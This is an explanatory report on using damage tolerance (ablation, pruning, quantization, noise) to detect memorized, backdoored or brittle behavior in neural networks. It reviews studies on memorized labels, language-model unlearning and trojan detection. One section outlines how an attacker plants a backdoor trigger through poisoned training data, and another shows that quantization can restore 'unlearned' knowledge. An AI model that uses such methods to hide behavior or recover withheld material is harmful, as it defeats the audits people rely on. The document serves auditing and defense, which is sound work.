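# Damage tolerance as a test for memorized, backdoored or brittle behavior in neural networks

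## Damage tests and what they measure

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through many steps of simple arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called *weights*. The weights hold what the network has learned and stay fixed once training ends. For each input, every unit (or neuron) multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums them and passes on a result, its *activation*, which therefore varies with the input. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, expresses the error as a single number, the *loss*, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

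In a damage test, researchers deliberately damage part of a trained network and, without retraining it, check which particular behaviors still work. A behavior is any mapping from a set of inputs to outputs that researchers can score, such as reciting a passage or refusing a dangerous request. Some behaviors fail sooner than others as the damage increases. A behavior's *damage tolerance* is how much damage of a stated kind it survives.

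Damage tests might help AI safety auditors determine why a network gives a correct or harmless answer. The network may have learned a general skill or memorized that one answer, or it may contain a hidden backdoor. Ordinary testing often can't distinguish these cases. If they failed at different levels of damage, an auditor could tell them apart by gradually increasing the damage and recording the order in which behaviors fail.

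### Kinds of damage

*Ablation* fixes the activation of a neuron, or of a larger component, at a constant. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used zero in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. In their image classifiers, fixing a unit at its average activation did more harm than fixing it at zero, so the test's result depends on the choice of constant.

*Pruning* permanently removes weights or neurons according to a rule. The simplest rule removes the weights closest to zero. A newer one, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives and removes the weights with the smallest products. The damage depends heavily on the rule, so the fraction of weights removed doesn't specify the damage unless the rule is also named. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, removed half the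 weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and tracked its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity rose by 30% under Wanda and more than a hundredfold under the simplest rule.

*Weight noise* adds a random number to every weight. Wang and Bagci scaled it to the spread of the weights in each matrix, so a setting of 0.1 disturbs every matrix by the same relative amount. The harm depends on how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights, which is called sharpness. *Activation noise* disturbs the units' outputs instead. Morcos and colleagues scaled it to each unit's variance and applied it to all units at once, which tests patterns spread across many units that ablating one unit at a time would not isolate.

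*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, by rounding it to the nearest point on a coarse grid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the standard formula for a group of weights w stored in N bits:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

If the largest weight in the group is 0.8 and N is 4 bits, the step Δ is 0.1, and weights of 0.37 and 0.43 both become 0.4. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625 and they round to different values. Engineers routinely quantize and prune models to make them cheaper to run, so much of the evidence on damage comes from work meant only to save memory.

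### Drawing a damage curve

A damage curve plots success at the behavior against the amount of damage. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a full curve in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They silenced randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and scored the damaged model on several benchmarks, including MMLU (four-option knowledge questions) and MATH500 (mathematics problems).

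| Neurons silenced at random | MMLU accuracy | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.713 | 0.496 |
| 0.1% | 0.705 | 0.478 |
| 0.3% | 0.698 | 0.404 |
| 0.6% | 0.579 | 0.220 |
| 0.8% | 0.518 | 0.106 |
| 1% | 0.497 | 0.130 |
| 3% | 0.214 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.186 | 0 |
| 7% | 0.044 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |

One way to summarize a damage curve is to find the amount of damage at which success halves. Using linear interpolation between the measured points, we estimate that the MATH500 score halves when about 0.55% of neurons are damaged and the MMLU score when about 2% are, so mathematics looks nearly four times as fragile.

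Much of that gap is an artifact. A model that guesses still gets a quarter of MMLU right, whereas guessing earns nothing on MATH500. Wang and Bagci correct for this by measuring ability above chance, relative to the intact model. If a(d) is accuracy at damage d and κ is the accuracy of guessing, the corrected score is

c(d) = (a(d) − κ) / (a(0) − κ)

On this scale, the model has lost half its MMLU ability when accuracy falls to 0.48, which happens when about 1.1% of neurons are damaged. Mathematics is then only twice as fragile as MMLU. The correction is debatable, because a badly damaged model may stop naming an option at all, which is presumably why MMLU accuracy can fall below 25%. When Wang and Bagci set chance to zero for every written answer, the order in which tasks failed still agreed across kinds of damage.

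The other common summary is the area under the curve, which Morcos and colleagues used. It includes every point, but it depends on where the horizontal axis stops, so areas are comparable only over the same range of damage. For the uncorrected curves above, scaled to start at 1, the areas are 0.28 for MMLU and 0.08 for MATH500 if the axis stops at 10%, and 0.86 and 0.58 if it stops at 1%.

The random choice of what to damage also adds noise to the results. The MATH500 score is slightly higher with 1% of neurons removed than with 0.8%, which is very unlikely to be a real effect. Morcos and colleagues averaged over ten random orders of removal, and Wang and Bagci averaged over three random draws. In Wang and Bagci's study, two runs with the same type and strength of random damage typically differed by about 12 percentage points on the same task. A smaller gap between two behaviors in a single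 run is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

### General ability under the same damage

Removing enough neurons from a network makes it fail at everything, so its failure at any one task is then uninformative. A useful damage test measures whether a behavior fails after less damage than the network's other behaviors.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between damaging one ability and damaging the whole model. The paper reports ablations of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Ablating five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by about 41 percentage points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by about one point. Ablating a single different head, in the model's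 second layer, lowered accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, but also by 63 on programming and 38 on the general benchmarks, and the model began repeating itself. Only the five-head result is evidence about mathematics in particular. In the rest of this report, a behavior is *brittle* if it disappears under damage that leaves general abilities largely intact.

Wang and Bagci put the comparison into a formula. Across 16 short-answer tasks and seven kinds of damage, they fitted

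c(d) ≈ exp(−n × h(d))

Here h(d) is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the task's fragility. Damage that halves the score on a task with n = 1 leaves a quarter of the score on a task with n = 2 and about 71% on a task with n = 0.5. The formula accounted for 87% to 95% of the variation under weight noise, random zeroing of weights and neuron ablation, and somewhat less under pruning, quantization and the removal of whole layers. It makes it possible to compare behaviors across types of damage measured in unrelated units, by measuring each behavior at the dose that halves the model's overall ability.

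Perplexity is the easiest measure of overall ability to compute, but it is a poor one. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) pruned GPT-2, a small early language model, and tested it on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must supply the recipient. One pruned version got only 17.7% right, far below the 50% expected by chance, because it systematically preferred the wrong name. Yet its perplexity was better than that of another version with randomly removed attention heads (74.6 against 140.1). Ji and colleagues report a starker case, in which a damaged Qwen3-8B scored zero on all four of their benchmarks while its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5.

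The comparison should also hold answer format and task difficulty fixed. Wang and Bagci found that a model was about five times as fragile on the same questions when it had to write its answer twice, separated by a comma, instead of once. Most of the extra errors contained the right answer but broke the template. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to distinguish two handwritten digits. Networks that separated 7 from 9 broke much sooner under pruning and noise than networks that separated 0 from 7. Both kinds were highly accurate on unseen images, so memorization doesn't explain the difference; the harder task left less room for error.

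### Random and targeted damage

*Random damage* affects parts of the network chosen without regard to the behavior being tested, while *targeted damage* affects the parts that the behavior depends on most. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

The table above shows that every benchmark score fell to zero only after random ablation reached about 10% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or about 144,000. Ji and colleagues caused the same collapse by silencing 90 selected neurons. They ran four prompts from different subjects through the model, ranked the neurons in each block by average activation, and kept those near the top for all four prompts. Silencing 90 random neurons lowered the MMLU score only from 0.713 to 0.706. Holding the selected 90 at their average activations instead of zeroing them was just as destructive, so the collapse was not a side effect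 of setting activations to an unnatural value.

That model is robust to accidental damage but fragile to damage chosen by an informed attacker, so a report of its damage tolerance has to specify which kind was tested.

Targeted damage requires first finding the targets. Bair and colleagues would have needed 5,120 evaluations of the model to test every head in turn and repeat the search five times. They needed as few as 100 by ablating random groups of heads, recording the score each time, and fitting a regression that assigns each head a share of the loss and forces most shares to zero. This method requires a way to score the behavior, so an auditor cannot use it to study behavior that appears only on a secret input without having that input.

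Ordinary compression falls between the two. Wanda selectively removes the weights that matter least for a sample of general text, so it can remove weights that matter for a behavior the sample never exercises.

### Three suspicions

An auditor might suspect that a behavior is memorized or backdoored, which describes where it came from, or brittle, which describes how it responds to damage. Memorized and backdoored behaviors can be either brittle or tolerant of damage, so experimenters need networks whose history they control.

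A behavior is memorized if the network gets a training example right only because that example was in the training data. Morcos and colleagues induced memorization by shuffling the labels of a share of the training images, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". No rule connects these images to their labels, so a network that reproduces the labels must have stored them. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained matched pairs of language models. One model in each pair was trained on an ordinary corpus, and the other on the same corpus with book passages, biographies and test questions added. Each text was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The texts inserted zero times serve as controls, because a model that completes one of them is predicting it well without having memorized it.

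A *backdoor*, or trojan, is a planted behavior that appears when the input contains a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, and otherwise stays hidden. An attacker usually plants one by adding the trigger to a small share of the training examples, changing their labels to the desired output, and training the model as normal. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, and *clean accuracy* is accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research program that built models with planted triggers and held them back to test competing detectors. The program also found that models learn "natural trojans", shortcuts that nobody planted, such as treating a grassy background as a sign of a cow. These shortcuts make it harder to tell an attacked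 model from one that merely learned badly, and attackers can exploit them in much the same way as planted triggers.

Brittleness is harder to plant cleanly, but *unlearning* has produced it by accident. In unlearning, developers train a finished model a little further so that it no longer reveals certain material, and they keep the changes small to preserve the rest of its behavior. The brittle behavior is the withholding of that material. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way still revealed 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average, and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

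*QUAIL* (2026) explains this by rounding: a weight that moved by less than half a quantization step will probably round to the same value as it would have before unlearning. In the example above, unlearning that moved a weight from 0.43 to 0.37 would not change its 4-bit value. Newer methods do better. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports less recovery at 4 bits after training the model to keep from producing the unlearned content across a wider range of weight changes. This brittleness comes from how the developers trained the model and is not inherent in unlearning.

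### Why memorizing might cost more

The reason to expect memorized behavior to break early is its description length, the number of bits in its shortest complete description. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten classes. Random labels take log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits each and can't be compressed, so a network that gets them all right must store about 166,000 bits for the labels alone. If the labels follow a pattern, the network can store that pattern instead, which may take far fewer bits.

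Morcos and colleagues argue from this that a memorizing network uses more of its capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to remove one it needs. If a network relies on a tenth of its units, five random removals miss all of them with probability 0.9⁵, about 0.59. If it relies on six tenths, the probability is 0.4⁵, about 0.01. Their ablation experiments on image classifiers matched this prediction.

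They limit the argument, however, to memorizing networks that use a non-negligible fraction of their capacity. A classifier trained only on shuffled labels meets this condition, but a language model that has memorized one phone number almost certainly does not. The texts that Wei and colleagues inserted, counting every repeat, make up 0.08% of their smaller training corpus, and they probably take up little room in the weights too. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect that one memorized item inside a capable model will be the first thing lost when the model is damaged.

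Morcos and colleagues also point out that a network with spare capacity could protect memorized information by storing copies of it in several units. The network would then tolerate more damage even though its behavior still came from memorization.

### A worked example of redundancy

Suppose a network has three behaviors, and each of its units is removed independently with probability 0.2. The first behavior needs all of five particular units, the second needs at least one of five units, and the third needs one particular unit.

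| What the behavior needs | Survives 20% random removal | Survives 50% random removal | Targeted removals that kill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of five units | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 | 0.03 | 1 |
| one particular unit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| any one of five units | 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997 | 0.97 | 5 |

The results in the table don't depend on how each behavior arose. The behavior that needs all five units could be honest arithmetic in several steps, and the one that needs a single unit could be a backdoor. The backdoor would then look considerably sturdier under random damage, because that damage is less likely to hit its one unit than to hit at least one of the five. Removing one well-chosen unit would destroy either behavior. The mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found are consistent with this. Heads identified on word problems also mattered for plain sums, and earlier work had already shown that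 two of them attend to the two numbers in a calculation. This appears to be a real skill, and removing five heads was enough to wreck it.

Averaging over many random draws can hide a behavior's dependence on a single unit. In any one draw the behavior is either present or absent, but its average declines smoothly in proportion to the damage. The spread between runs therefore contains information that is lost in the average.

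Real units are not independent either, because the rest of the network adjusts when part of it fails. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this on the same kind of two-name sentences that Faumi used, tracking the gap between the model's logits (raw scores) for the two names. In Pythia-410M, a small research model with 410 million weights, they crudely quantized ten heads that retrieve the right name. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the gap in the output fell by only 0.54. Part of the recovery came from later heads that normally suppress the answer and suppressed it less when it reached them weaker. Larger models recovered less. Given the same loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered all of it, while a 12-billion-weight model from the same family, trained on the same data, was still 0.38 logits short.

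Damage tolerance is direct evidence of how redundantly a network carries a behavior and how widely the behavior is spread through it. It can only support inferences about how the behavior originated, and these are only as reliable as the comparisons behind them, both with networks of known history and similar size and training, and with other behaviors of similar difficulty.

### Base rates

Even a good damage test can flag mostly clean models when backdoors are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of models in circulation have a backdoor, and that a damage test flags 90% of those and 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 with a backdoor and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, about 15%, would have a backdoor.

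The same test looks excellent in a laboratory where half the models are backdoored, because about 95% of its flags would be correct. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through an example with almost identical numbers for software that detects AI-written essays. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tests language models as judges of hidden intentions in other models' outputs. It also finds that precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls sharply when only 5% of the outputs contain hidden intentions.

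The false-alarm rate may also differ between laboratory tests and real use. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines weights directly. Its published false-alarm rate came from clean models all trained with one recipe. In a set of six clean models that included some trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the detector flagged two. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms. Six models are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if the detector flagged a third of clean models in the example above, fewer than 3% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

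A second test with the original error rates would raise the share from 15% to about 77% if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But two damage tests may well make related mistakes, since a clean model that depends on a few units for some difficult task could fail both for that reason.

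## Ablating image classifiers that memorized labels

Morcos and colleagues were the first to use damage to detect memorization. They asked whether a network that memorizes its training images breaks sooner than one that *generalizes*, meaning it also does well on images outside its training set. Engineers had long removed units from networks to shrink them, and a few researchers had used ablation to measure robustness.

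### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier: a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network on ImageNet (a far larger set of photographs). They shuffled varying shares of the labels and trained each network until its answers matched nearly all the labels, including the shuffled ones.

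They then fixed the units at zero, one after another in random order, and measured accuracy as they went. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole *feature map*, the output of one pattern detector across the entire image. They ablated only the last three layers of these networks. They measured accuracy on training images, since no network can predict a shuffled label for a new image. Every accuracy curve therefore starts near 100% and ends at chance, and the curves differ only in how fast they fall.

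On all three datasets, accuracy fell faster in the networks that had learned shuffled labels, although it did not always fall faster when a larger share of the labels was shuffled. Adding activation noise instead of ablating units gave the same result on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorize them, so these experiments did not show whether the test works on normally trained networks. To find out, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200, networks with a larger generalization error had a smaller area under the ablation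 curve, but much of the difference was a jump between separate clusters of networks rather than a gradual change.

They also trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings. The area under the damage curve and the test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.914, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they used the area to choose among 48 randomly selected settings, they picked the best one only 13% of the time, one of the best five 83% of the time, and one of the best ten 98% of the time. On average, test accuracy with the chosen setting was about one percentage point lower than with the best. The damage curve, which requires no test images, was therefore better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one.

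In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) found a weaker correlation, −0.61, between the area under the random ablation curve and the generalization error across 96 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with varied settings. They used a different correlation measure and a different range of settings, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the test's accuracy probably depends a good deal on which networks one compares.

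### Dropout and batch normalization

*Dropout* directly trains a network to tolerate damage by switching off a random share of its units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, on both true and fully shuffled labels. All of them lost very little training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels failed much sooner than those trained on true labels, which were about equally robust at every dropout rate.

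Their explanation is that memorizing networks store redundant copies of memorized items, but training rewards only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. Ablation beyond that rate starts to remove every copy of some items. An auditor who ablated 20% of the units in a network trained with 30% dropout might therefore see no sign of memorization, but would see it clearly at 50%. This is a good reason to measure the whole curve and to find out how the developers trained the network.

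*Batch normalization* rescales each unit's activations to a common average and spread across a batch of training examples. CIFAR-10 networks trained on true labels withstood ablation far better with batch normalization than without it. A large gap in damage tolerance between two networks could therefore arise because only one uses batch normalization, even if neither was trained on shuffled labels.

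### Removing the most important directions

All of these ablations were random. Morcos and colleagues also compared each unit's preference for a single class with the rise in loss after its removal, and found that the units that respond to only one class were not the most important. The correlation was 0.095 in the MNIST network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the units with the strongest preferences tended to matter less.

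Collins and colleagues instead used two standard methods to look for important *directions*, which are patterns of activity across many units. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. Non-negative matrix factorization finds a small set of patterns that approximate the activations as closely as possible using only addition. Suppose A is a table of activations with one row per image and one column per unit, and Aₖ is the best approximation of A that uses only k patterns. Passing Aₖ to the next layer keeps only the main patterns, and passing A − Aₖ removes them.

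Keeping only the main patterns from non-negative factorization reduced accuracy more in the networks that had memorized shuffled labels, as random ablation had. Removing those patterns reversed the order, with the networks trained on true labels losing the most accuracy.

Both results follow from how the networks arrange their activations. A network that has learned what frogs look like produces similar activations in its deeper layers for different frogs, so a few patterns carry almost all the information it uses, and removing them leaves little. Images that share a shuffled label have nothing else in common, so a network that memorized them uses many patterns, and much of its information remains when the main ones are removed.

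Random ablation does limited damage to a pattern shared by many units. If a pattern is spread evenly over 500 units, removing 100 of them at random weakens it by a fifth, whereas removing the pattern itself erases it from all 500. The rule that memorizing networks break first therefore holds for random damage but can fail for targeted damage. An auditor who applied the rule after removing principal directions could mistake the network that generalizes for the one that memorized.

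### Damage during training

A later paper, with Morcos among its authors, reports what looks like the opposite relationship between fragility and generalization. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, pruned networks several times during training and let them continue learning after each cut. They defined the instability of a cut as the share of test accuracy lost immediately afterwards:

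instability = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% is an instability of 0.25, and stability is 1 minus instability, or 0.75. On CIFAR-10, less stable pruning led to higher final test accuracy. The correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18, two standard convolutional designs. Removing the largest filters (the weights that produce one feature map) initially lowered accuracy more than removing the smallest, but the network often ended up more accurate.

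The number of weights removed can't explain this, because the pruning methods removed equal numbers. The removal didn't have to be permanent either, since setting filters to zero for 50 training batches and then letting them learn again brought a similar benefit. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that pruning acts as noise that the remaining weights learn to withstand. The benefit has a limit, though. Removing the largest filters was already very disruptive, and removing more of them at once made the final network worse.

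The two findings are compatible because Morcos and colleagues damaged finished networks and measured what they lost, while Bartoldson and colleagues damaged networks during training, when they could still recover. The networks that had gone through harsher cuts ended up tolerating larger changes to their weights, which supports the link between damage tolerance and generalization in finished networks. But a steep loss of accuracy after a cut made during training isn't evidence that the network has memorized its data.

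### The units behind one wrong label

An auditor usually wants to know about one behavior, which comparisons between whole networks don't isolate. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested training examples one at a time. They gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label chosen at random and trained a small residual network, ResNet-9, until it reproduced nearly all the labels. For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled training images, they then counted how many units they had to remove to change the network's answer.

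Their search is *greedy*: it takes the best single step each time without planning ahead. For a given image, it uses gradients to estimate which unit's removal would most increase the loss on that image while increasing the loss on other training images as little as possible. It fixes that unit at zero and checks the prediction. If the prediction hasn't changed, the search repeats the calculation on the damaged network and removes another unit. Throughout, it averages the network's output over five copies of the image with random noise added, so that it doesn't exploit an accidental sensitivity to the exact pixels.

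Changing the answer required removing an average of 5.1 units for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. More than 90% of the mislabeled images needed fewer than ten removals. These counts are upper limits, because a greedy search can miss a smaller combination of units. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10% higher after removing the units behind a wrong label than after removing those behind a correct one.

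The count can be used to detect mislabeled data. Its AUC was 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen mislabeled image needs fewer removals than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one about 89% of the time. Two existing methods scored 0.87 and 0.93. One records how late in training the network learns each example, and the other records how quickly the network forgets an example after training stops using it. Counting units requires only the finished network and the suspect example, so an auditor could do it without access to the training run.

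This result is compatible with the argument that memorization takes up more of a network's capacity, because that argument is about the total. A tenth of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 5,000 wrong labels, and a network can use a lot of capacity on 5,000 exceptions while using little on each. The two experiments also use different kinds of damage. The 5.1 removals were carefully targeted, so on their own they don't show how removing units at random would affect a wrong label.

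### Resetting whole layers

Several earlier studies located memorization in a network's last few layers. Maini and colleagues instead found that the units responsible for wrong labels were spread across many layers, in much the same places as the units responsible for correct ones. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about where memorization occurs.

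They also damaged whole layers. They saved the weights after every epoch, or pass through the training data, and then replaced one layer's weights in the finished network with an earlier version. The network learned the wrong labels late and predicted fewer than 20% of them until epoch 30 of 50. If the last layers stored those labels, returning one of these layers to its state before epoch 30 should have erased many of them, but it had little effect. Some other layers did matter, but which ones varied between network designs, and they also mattered for the correctly labeled images.

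In a second experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others, and retrained that layer on correctly labeled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images the wrong labels it had memorized, although the retraining had not included those images. The other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

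A failure in this experiment would have been harder to interpret, because the retrained layer might have settled on different weights from the original. On MNIST, one retrained layer passed 70% accuracy on the wrong labels partway through training but finished below 10%, so the information was evidently available even though the layer wasn't using it by the end.

The same kind of memory can survive the resetting of a whole layer yet disappear when about five units are removed. Rewinding replaces a layer with an earlier version that still works, so it undoes only that layer's late changes. The greedy search targets a single label and can remove units from several layers. A report that memorized examples "survived the loss of a layer" is therefore weak evidence about whether they would survive ablation.

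### Forcing memories into chosen units

If each memory depends on a few scattered units, training might be able to confine all the memories to units chosen in advance. Maini and colleagues tried this with *example-tied dropout*. They kept a fixed share of the units in each layer always active and called these generalization units. They assigned each training example a small set of the remaining units, which were active only when the network was training on that example. The generalization units could learn what many images have in common, while an exception could rely on its assigned units. At test time, they switched off all the units assigned to individual examples.

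The table gives the results for three datasets with 10% wrong labels. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, before | Wrong labels reproduced, after | Correct labels reproduced, after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 3.1% | 90.8% | 79.3%, 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 99.0%, 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% | 1.4% | 95.8% | 89.5%, 89.6% |

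The figures after removal are close to what a network would score if it had never seen the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the damaged network gets 17.3% of new images wrong. If it made errors at the same rate on the mislabeled images, spread evenly over the nine incorrect classes, it would give the assigned wrong label about 1.9% of the time by chance. The same calculation gives about 0.1% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN. The removal therefore erased nearly all the memorized labels, and the network usually gave the true class instead.

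A CIFAR-10 network trained with ordinary dropout and a comparable share of active units still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels. With private sets of a fixed size, raising the proportion of shared generalization units from 10% to 60% increased the share of correct labels kept from 84.2% to 93.0%, but also increased the share of wrong labels kept from 2.9% to 4.9%.

The separation may be harder to achieve in language models. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tested a related method, in which training on repeated texts could change only one set of neurons and training on all other texts could change only another. The model performed worse than a normally trained one even before any neurons were removed. Removing the memorization neurons also harmed its general performance more as training went on, so confining a memory to known neurons doesn't ensure that the rest of the model will work well without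 them. *FairDropout* (2025) applies example-tied dropout to a different problem, networks that rely on misleading features such as an image's background.

### Images that pruned networks forget

The wrong labels in these experiments were artificial. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied which ordinary images networks classify differently after losing weights. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each of several levels of pruning, removing the smallest weights gradually during training. They called a test image a *pruning identified exemplar* if the most common prediction among the 30 unpruned networks differed from the most common prediction among the 30 networks at a given pruning level.

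Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but it changed the networks' most common answer for 10.3% of the test images. These images were already hard for the unpruned networks, which got only 39.8% of a sample of them right. Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images, without telling them which ones pruning had affected.

| What people saw in the image | Affected by pruning | Not affected |
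|---|---|---|
| label wrong, or too little information to choose one | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| several objects that could each give the label | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| a class very similar to other classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Wrong labels were more common among the images affected by pruning, but at most a fifth of those images were mislabeled. A much larger share required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab. Among photographs of celebrities' faces, pruning had a greater effect on images with rare attributes.

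Some of the disagreement probably has nothing to do with damage, because two groups of 30 networks can easily favor different answers on an ambiguous picture. Storing weights as 16-bit numbers lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points but changed the most common answer on 2,019 ImageNet images, more than the 1,819 changed by removing 30% of the weights. Comparing two groups of unpruned networks would show how many such changes to expect without pruning. Removing 90% of the weights changed the answer on 5,136 images, well above both figures, so heavy pruning almost certainly had an effect of its own.

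This study is only indirect evidence about memorization, because the networks kept learning as they lost weights and the affected images came from the test set, which the networks could not have memorized. But it shows that an average can hide losses on difficult and unusual cases. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues similarly found, in *Lost in Pruning*, that networks that kept their test accuracy after pruning and retraining could be much more brittle on noisy or altered images. In medicine, the unusual cases may be the important ones. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned up to 95% of the weights in networks trained on medical images in which some serious conditions are rare. They recommend looking beyond average performance when judging a compressed model.

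### Rare examples that are correct

Memorizing some correctly labeled examples can help a network classify new ones. Many datasets have a *long tail*, a large number of unusual cases that each appear once or twice. For example, a training set might contain a single photograph of a kiwi, labeled "bird". The features that identify most birds may not help, so the network has to memorize this one. One photograph isn't enough to show whether the label is an error or the kiwi is an uncommon bird, but a network that memorizes it will probably recognize the next kiwi as well. Maini and colleagues cite theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman, and later work with Chiyuan Zhang, which argues that with long-tailed data a network must memorize rare examples to generalize as well as possible. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* describes supporting evidence that particular training examples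 affect whether a network correctly classifies rare images it hasn't seen.

Atypical images count as memorized even though their labels are correct. Maini and colleagues repeated their layer experiments on these images with their original labels, and the results matched those for mislabeled images. Retraining any one layer on typical images alone still gave 100% accuracy on the atypical ones.

Example-tied dropout shows that treating every fragile answer as a mistake would reject many correct ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, switching off the private units removed about 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong labels, but also about 4,100 (9.1%) of the 45,000 original labels. Roughly 46% of the answers that disappeared were therefore the dataset's own labels. Some of these were existing errors in the dataset and others belonged to ambiguous pictures, but many belonged to valid, unusual images.

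*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) is the nearest thing to a replication with naturally rare examples. You, Dai and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. A network can do well by looking at the background, but this fails for the few land birds on water and waterbirds on land. They ranked the feature maps of a 50-layer network by how strongly the loss on each group responded to them, then set the top one, two or three to zero. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 percentage points on the common groups and by as much as 11.96 on the rare groups.

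This gap could also arise if many of the rare images were close to the boundary between the two answers, where a small disturbance can change the result whether or not the network has memorized anything. Many presumably were, since the undamaged network got about 97% of the common training images right but only 48% and 70% of the two rare groups. However, accuracy on *test* images from the rare groups, which should lie near the boundary too, remained fairly stable under the same damage. Memorization therefore probably accounts for at least part of the effect. In either case, the fragile answers included correct ones about real birds.

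### Memorized pictures in image generators

Image generators can memorize whole pictures instead of labels. A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a written prompt. With some prompts, the model produces a near copy of a training image whatever noise it starts from. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) studied 500 such prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used public model, and searched for the neurons responsible for the copying in the layers through which the prompt influences the image.

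The method first selects neurons whose activation on a memorized prompt is at least five standard deviations from their average. It adds others with high activations and gradually lowers the threshold until silencing the whole set stops the copying. It then switches layers and single neurons back on to find which ones must stay off to prevent copying. For prompts that reproduced a training image exactly, the median number of neurons was four, and for 28 prompts the number was one.

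Silencing these neurons lowered a standard score of similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while silencing the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Memorized pictures were extremely fragile under targeted damage but hardly affected by a small amount of random damage, like the behavior in the earlier worked example that depends on a single unit. Some of the neurons were involved in more than one picture. Two of them, one associated with images of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the exactly copied prompts. Even when Hintersdorf and colleagues silenced 750 neurons, the quality of other images barely changed.

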